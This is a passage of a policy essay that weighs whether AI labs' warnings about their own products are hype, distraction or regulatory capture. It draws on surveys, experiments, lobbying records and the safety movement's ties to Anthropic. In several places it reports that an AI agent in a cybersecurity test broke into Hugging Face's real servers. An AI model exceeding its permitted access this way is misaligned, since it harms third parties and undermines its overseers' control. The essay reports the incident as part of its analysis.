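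European law goes further than the American laws on either reading of them, because it requires outside evaluation and allows fines big enough to matter to a large company. It also led OpenAI to put manipulation back on its list of dangers. Meta refused to sign the code, which suggests that it expected the terms to be a burden.

The movement therefore won some of its smaller demands, mainly publication, incident reports and, in some places, outside checks, but not a lasting promise to stop. The companies made that promise at Seoul, but no legislature wrote it into law, and by July 2026 the index's reviewers had found that four of the leading labs had weakened or abandoned it.

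## Whether the companies' warnings are hype, distraction or regulatory capture

In 2026 AI companies warned more loudly about their own products but promised less about when they would stop, and many people began to doubt the warnings. Alexander thinks the doubters are wrong, and he sorts their suspicions into three kinds. The first is that companies talk about danger to make their products sound powerful. The second is that they talk about extinction to distract people from plagiarism or water use. The third, and most popular, is that they want rules that only a few big, well-connected companies can meet.

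Calling the warnings hype, distraction or regulatory capture combines a claim about their effects with a claim about the companies' motives. The two claims need separate evidence, because a sincere warning can still benefit the company that gives it.

### Danger as advertising

Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, uses the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a technology's sales pitch and turns it into a warning. For example, someone who says AI will soon replace every office worker is repeating a sales claim, even if he thinks the result would be terrible. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a podcast episode with Vinsel, applies the idea to talk of AI doom. Its introduction says people tell you that new technologies could ruin us all "when they're selling something".

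Vinsel also blames critics who have nothing to sell. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises a 2024 essay in which he complains that progressive academics condemn the harms of technology but study the latest hyped inventions, which few people use yet, instead of whatever is hurting people now.

John Thickstun of Cornell University makes the case against OpenAI in particular. When the company announced its language model GPT-2 in 2019, it held back the full version at first because people might misuse it. After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, Thickstun told Hindustan Times that the disclosure was "primarily a public-relations story" and part of a campaign that had begun with GPT-2. On his account, OpenAI says its technology is dangerous but wants people to hear that it is "powerful and worthy of large investments". The argument needs four claims:

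1. OpenAI says its technology is dangerous.
2. People who hear this conclude that the technology is powerful.
3. Investors and customers pay more for powerful technology, so the warnings make money.
4. OpenAI gives the warnings for that reason.

OpenAI says its technology is dangerous, and there is some evidence that such warnings make AI sound powerful. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) found that people shown headlines about AI as a threat to humanity rated it as more capable of causing a catastrophe than people shown no headlines, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But people who think AI is more capable of causing a catastrophe don't necessarily think it is better at ordinary work such as accounting.

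It is harder to show that the warnings make money. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, note that funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to $25.2 billion, but they found no evidence that talk of existential risk caused this. They think it more likely that ChatGPT attracted the money and that the boom then made people worry. They also note that tobacco and energy executives have usually played down the dangers of their products. This comparison is less convincing because the danger of an AI, unlike that of a cigarette, may well be a sign of a more capable product.

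A warning can make a model look impressive if the danger is that it could design a virus, but not if the danger is that it ignores its instructions, because businesses want software that does as it is told. OpenAI's account of the attack on Hugging Face was partly a warning about a model ignoring instructions. Hindustan Times played the attack down, arguing that agents in a cybersecurity test are expected to look for ways into systems. But nobody expected them to break into another company's real servers. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, also described the breach, saying a Chinese model had become "a key part of our defense" during it, so OpenAI did not invent the incident, however it chose to present it.

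The claim about motive is the weakest of the four, at least for Amodei. Alexander describes OpenAI's early years as a struggle between Amodei's pro-safety faction and Greg Brockman's pro-business faction, in which the business faction usually won. He writes that Amodei constantly insisted their work was too dangerous to release. If danger were simply good marketing, the business faction should have welcomed these warnings. Alexander is arguing a case, but his account fits Amodei's documented interest in the subject since 2013. It is much weaker evidence about the executives in the business faction.

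### Catastrophe as a distraction

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", in an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and discusses. Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, gives a more detailed version of the argument. He works at Queen's University Belfast, and his reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments and companies use "AI safety" mainly for failures that are unexpected or visible.
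2. Much of the harm AI does today is hidden inside ordinary decisions.
3. People can't find hidden harm unless companies open their systems to inspection, which the safety agenda hardly asks for.
4. A harmful system can therefore pass as "safe AI", and regulators pay less attention to the harm.

A program can reject a job applicant for reasons linked to her gender or race even if it has no bug and hasn't been hacked. If it gives no reason, she may have no way to prove that it treated her unfairly. Deepak P. describes three kinds of openness that could help: publishing the code and training data, stating the goals a system serves (such as raising profits), and justifying each decision. President Biden's 2023 order was much narrower, asking developers to share safety results with the government.

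He is right that safety frameworks do little for this applicant. SB 53, for example, doesn't require a company to explain why its model turned somebody down. But his evidence that the new vocabulary changed the law is thin. He observes that the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act used "safety" mostly for the safety of people, while a press release from December 2023 said the Act would ensure that AI itself "is safe". The press release isn't the text of the law, and the same sentence included a promise that AI would respect fundamental rights.

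Swoboda and colleagues examined whether warnings about extinction had distracted politicians from present harms. In 2024 Governor Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content, and vetoed the one on catastrophic risk. Biden's order also dealt with present harms. Swoboda and colleagues cite data suggesting that public interest in AI ethics held steady or grew after extinction became news, and that funders kept supporting organisations that work on it. One of the paper's authors, Risto Uuk, is at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. He is therefore not a neutral judge, but Newsom's decisions on the bills can be checked in the public record.

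Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing prejudice from training data might be a priority for someone worried about today's systems but useless against a superintelligent one. They defend the Bletchley summit's emphasis on existential risk by comparing it to climate summits, where governments discuss global warming more than local air pollution.

Hoes and Gilardi tested whether warnings about existential risk distract the public from AI's immediate harms. Between February and June 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines with short introductions on one topic, which was existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ only in topic. Participants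 then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, and how much they would matter.

In the third study, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than a catastrophe. If extinction headlines were a distraction, they should have lowered people's ratings of immediate harms. The table shows how much the headlines changed those ratings, compared with the control group.

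| Rating of immediate harms | First measurement | Repeat in the third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The fall of 0.42 fits the distraction argument, but it disappeared when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the measurement. They also corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested, because running more tests makes chance findings more likely. After this correction, the fall narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Only the rise of 0.18, which runs counter to the distraction argument, met that standard.

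*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The experiments don't support so broad a conclusion, because they measured only how people felt after reading a few headlines once. A legislator who worries about two problems may still have time to write a bill on only one. The experiments also included nobody from poorer countries. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that rich countries' talk of existential risk attracts investment while ignoring people who are already suffering, citing misinformation in Kenya as an example of present harm.

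Warning of extinction might also suit the companies because, of all the dangers they could raise, it may be the least likely to provoke protests. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that such warnings have not produced sustained public mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to imagine. They also tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern rises when the subject is closer to home, such as jobs, relationships or mental health. But many campaigners who wanted protests also chose to warn of extinction.

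### Rules that shut out rivals

David Sacks accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture in October 2025, when he was President Trump's AI adviser. The computer scientist Andrew Ng has argued that some large companies encourage fears of extinction because they would rather not compete with freely available models. Hindustan Times makes a similar case, saying that the labs present themselves as "the only adults in the room" and then ask for regulation on terms they can easily meet. Spelled out, the argument is:

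1. The leading labs warn that advanced AI is too dangerous to leave unregulated.
2. Governments respond with rules that are expensive to follow.
3. The leading labs can afford to follow them, but smaller or cheaper rivals can't.
4. The labs give the warnings in order to get this result.

Suppose a law requires every developer to pay for a $5 million audit each year. A lab with $20 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.025% of it on the audit, while a start-up with $20 million would spend 25%. The lab might support the law because it could drive the start-up out of business.

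American labs also have rivals they would gain from excluding. According to Hindustan Times, the Chinese company Z.ai charged $1.40 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) sent to its GLM-5.2 model and $4.40 per million the model generated. Anthropic charged about $5 and $25 for Claude Opus 4.8. A million of each would therefore cost $5.80 from Z.ai and about $30 from Anthropic. Z.ai also published its model under a licence that lets anyone use it commercially.

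The American laws that have passed, SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, put their main duties on large companies, so unlike the imaginary audit they leave the start-up alone. The labs' lobbying also doesn't look much like a campaign for barriers, since OpenAI, Google and Meta all objected to SB 1047. Hindustan Times itself reports that 25 technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed a letter warning against regulation that would "drive innovation overseas".

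The newspaper thinks OpenAI's messaging has worked "to an extent", because days after the Hugging Face disclosure, American lawmakers moved to require a "kill switch" to let the government turn off misbehaving AI tools. This is a strange example of success, because a company seeking protection from its competitors would be unlikely to ask for a switch that the government could use on its own products.

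Limits on selling advanced chips to China are better evidence for the capture argument. Amodei wants to tighten them so that China can't overtake America during a slowdown, but tighter limits would also directly handicap some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors. His support for them therefore can't show whether his stated aim or his company's income matters more to him.

### Evaluations as a substitute for law

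Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, make nearly the opposite accusation, that companies can use safety techniques to keep binding rules away. They build on the legal scholar Tim Wu, who in 2003 described how the makers of file-sharing programs designed them to reduce the burden of copyright law. Wu distinguished between avoiding an existing law and changing what the law will be.

Their examples of avoidance mostly concern privacy. In 2018 Google and Mastercard agreed to compare encrypted records to find out whether people who saw an online advertisement later bought something in a shop. Google said the encryption stopped either company from seeing the other's personally identifiable information. With such an arrangement, a company can argue that privacy law doesn't apply, even though it has learned what it wanted about its customers.

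The argument about AI safety concerns changing the law, and it centres on evaluations of what a model can do. Yew and Judge describe a loop:

- Companies present evaluations as rigorous enough to support voluntary promises of the form "if a model can do this, we will add that safeguard".
- When legislators propose something binding, companies say that the science of evaluation is too young. In 2024 Amodei told California that this was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".
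- Companies and governments pay for more research. Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI help to finance an AI Safety Fund, for example, which gives grants to independent researchers.
- The research makes the voluntary promises look more scientific, so a law seems less necessary.

Yew and Judge compare this with the credit-rating agencies, which had reason to rate banks' bonds generously because the banks paid them.

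Yew and Judge find a similar problem in alignment methods that use one AI system to correct another, such as Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against a written list of principles. Companies promote these methods as needing less human labour. Yew and Judge worry that regulators will then overlook the people who still label data and test models, and that it will be harder to say who is liable when something goes wrong. They report that a unit of the European Parliament wrote that Constitutional AI "ensures" that a system follows its rules, which no training method can guarantee.

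They don't claim that these techniques fail or that companies are lying about them. METR, which wanted companies to commit to pausing, also called the science very new, and that description can be true and still help to delay a law.

The companies' own writing supports the loop more strongly than later events do. California passed SB 53 anyway, and the EU's code requires outside evaluation of the riskiest models in most cases. The theory is also hard to disprove, because a company that skips tests looks careless and one that runs them looks as if it is trying to head off regulation. But Anthropic has since provided another example. After arguing that the science was too immature for a strict law, it cited ambiguous tests as a reason for dropping its general promise to stop.

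Yew and Judge and the people who allege capture could both be right, because a company can resist some rules and seek others. Yew and Judge cite the scholar Rodrigo Ochigame, who argued in 2019 that technology companies like voluntary rules best, followed by rules that require technical changes without much loss of profit. A lab with these preferences would fight a strict bill, accept a mild one when it could no longer avoid legislation, and try to add provisions that hurt its rivals.

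Companies may also want different policies. Meta, which has published the weights of many of its models, gains from exemptions for open models, while Anthropic, which sells access to Claude, gains more from limits on Chinese competition. A company's position can also change. Altman seemed to confirm the capture argument when he asked for licences, and the opposite argument when he later opposed them.

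Between 2024 and 2026, OpenAI, Google and Meta spent more effort opposing strict rules than asking for them, so avoiding regulation explains more of their behavior than regulatory capture does. Neither theory easily explains why Anthropic funded a group that supports AI safeguards, or why Amodei proposed letting a regulator block his company's releases, though a cynic could say he expects the proposal to fail.

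### Alexander's replies

Alexander calls all three stories "clearly false". His first reason is that experts who don't work for big AI companies are just as worried as those who do. He says most of the researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues in 2024 were academics with no company affiliation. Many of them feared extinction or something as bad, and 72% wanted safety research to get higher priority. In an older survey of machine-learning researchers, cited by Hoes and Gilardi, the median respondent put the chance of such an outcome at 5%, so the worry doesn't seem to have begun with the companies' recent publicity.

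Alexander also points to the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio now campaign about the danger, while Yann LeCun, who runs an AI company worth $3 billion, says he isn't worried. Alexander writes that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company. This is slightly wrong, because Hinton worked at Google until 2023, when he quit to speak freely. But his quitting strengthens Alexander's point, since he gave up a job to give warnings that the companies supposedly wanted people to hear.

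This is good evidence that the companies didn't make the danger up, but it can't show why they keep warning about it. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how Baptists and bootleggers in the American South both supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. The Baptists thought drinking was wrong, and the bootleggers wanted to be the only people selling. A survey of the Baptists would have found that they were sincere without revealing anything about the bootleggers' motives.

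Alexander therefore needs his second reason, that the companies' leaders were worried long before they had companies. The 2013 transcript only partly supports this in Amodei's case.

Alexander's remaining reason is that the plots would be "incredibly dumb". Swoboda and colleagues similarly argue that distraction would probably backfire, because a company that frightened politicians about the future would invite more regulation in the present. This is a strong objection to the idea that the warnings are a careful plan, but a weaker one to the idea that they are a habit. A company's staff may notice that talking about danger gets them invited to summits and quoted in newspapers, and do more of it without anyone working out where it will lead.

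### Sincere speakers and useful effects

Alexander mostly answers claims about motive, while Yew and Judge mostly describe effects, so they can both be right. For example, a researcher might join a lab because she fears a catastrophe and spend a year building a genuine test for dangerous abilities. The lab's lobbyist might then sincerely tell a legislator that the company already runs excellent tests and that a law requiring an outside audit would be premature. The law could end up weaker without anyone having lied.

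Money can have the same effect without changing anyone's beliefs. Training a frontier model costs so much that a lab needs large investors or a rich parent company, and they expect a return. A policy employee who proposes a rule that would stop the next release will probably persuade fewer colleagues than one who proposes a new reporting template. Over several years, the company's idea of a sensible safety rule can grow closer to the template. Stratigaki described a similar change in the European Union.

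A selfish motive also doesn't make a warning false. Critics who want to show that the danger is small need a different argument, and Swoboda and colleagues examine two. One is that the real problem is human carelessness and malice, which we should deal with anyway. They agree that we should, but think we may need to study the extreme scenarios to find out which kinds of carelessness matter most.

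The other argument is that people will have many chances to intervene before a machine can threaten humanity. Steven Pinker wrote that the way to deal with a doomsday computer is "don't build one". Swoboda and colleagues doubt that people could count on intervening once a superintelligent system exists, because it might persuade or outwit them. That leaves earlier chances, such as the decision whether to build it. Pinker's advice works only if the people building the machine are willing to stop, and most of the leading labs have weakened their promises to do so.

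### Staff and money

The AI safety movement helped build Anthropic, one of the companies it now argues about. Wealthy supporters of the movement invested in Anthropic early on, and 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with roots in effective altruism, has recommended jobs there. Paul Christiano's career also shows how close the movement and the company are. He worked with Amodei at OpenAI, left in 2021, helped design the responsible scaling policy, and was for a time one of the trustees who help oversee Anthropic.

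Some people in the movement think this closeness did serious damage, and that the researchers who founded Anthropic sped up the technology they feared. Amodei helped lead the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3. In January 2020 he and several future co-founders published a paper on scaling laws that any competitor could read. It showed that language models improve predictably as their size, training data and computing power increase. The journalist Karen Hao reports that Amodei wanted OpenAI to scale its language model as fast as possible but not release it immediately, so that the company would have a lead.

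The usual defence is that somebody else would have built these models soon anyway, and that it was better for careful people to build them first and use the time to make them safe. Critics answer that Google had invented the underlying method and was in no great hurry until ChatGPT appeared. Neither side can prove what would otherwise have happened between 2019 and 2022. But if the critics are right, the worst effect of the movement's ties to the labs came from sincere people, before any company had written a safety policy.

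The case for working inside a lab is stronger for technical jobs than for policy ones. An engineer who makes a model more predictable is usually helping both the public and her employer, since customers want predictable models too. She may also be the first to notice something alarming. For a lobbyist or policy adviser, the most useful law might be one that would cost the employer a great deal. Channelling is most likely in these jobs, where someone who would have campaigned for a strict law from outside now has a salary and shares, and works on improving the wording of a mild one.

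Outside critics can speak freely, but they lose access to unreleased models and depend on what the labs choose to publish. Several of the best-known critics used to work at the labs. Alexander names Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions when he resigned from Anthropic. Alexander says Coxon left because he thought the company was "gambling with our lives".

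### Whether the movement looks away

Trumpy's third condition for co-optation is that the movement ignores the gap between a company's words and its conduct. These resignations are strong evidence that it does not. Kokotajlo and Coxon knew the companies well and spoke out despite having a great deal to lose.

The agreement that Kokotajlo refused to sign shows a problem with the condition, though. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2024 whistleblower complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which alleged that OpenAI's contracts stopped employees from warning regulators about risks. Someone bound by such a contract may see the gap clearly and say nothing, which from outside looks the same as not noticing it. People who stay quiet to protect their shares aren't fooled, as Trumpy's theory seems to imply they would be, but the company benefits from their silence just as much.

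Trumpy was also writing about Greenpeace, a single organisation that could decide to embarrass Coca-Cola. The AI safety movement has no leadership that could make such a decision, so parts of it condemn a lab while other parts work for it. Sometimes the same researcher criticises Anthropic's latest policy and applies for a job there, and may have good reasons for both.

A lab needs the movement mostly for its people. If they refused to join, or left together, the lab would notice quickly. A single resignation like Coxon's hurts it much less, as long as another qualified applicant thinks the job is the best available way to make AI safe.
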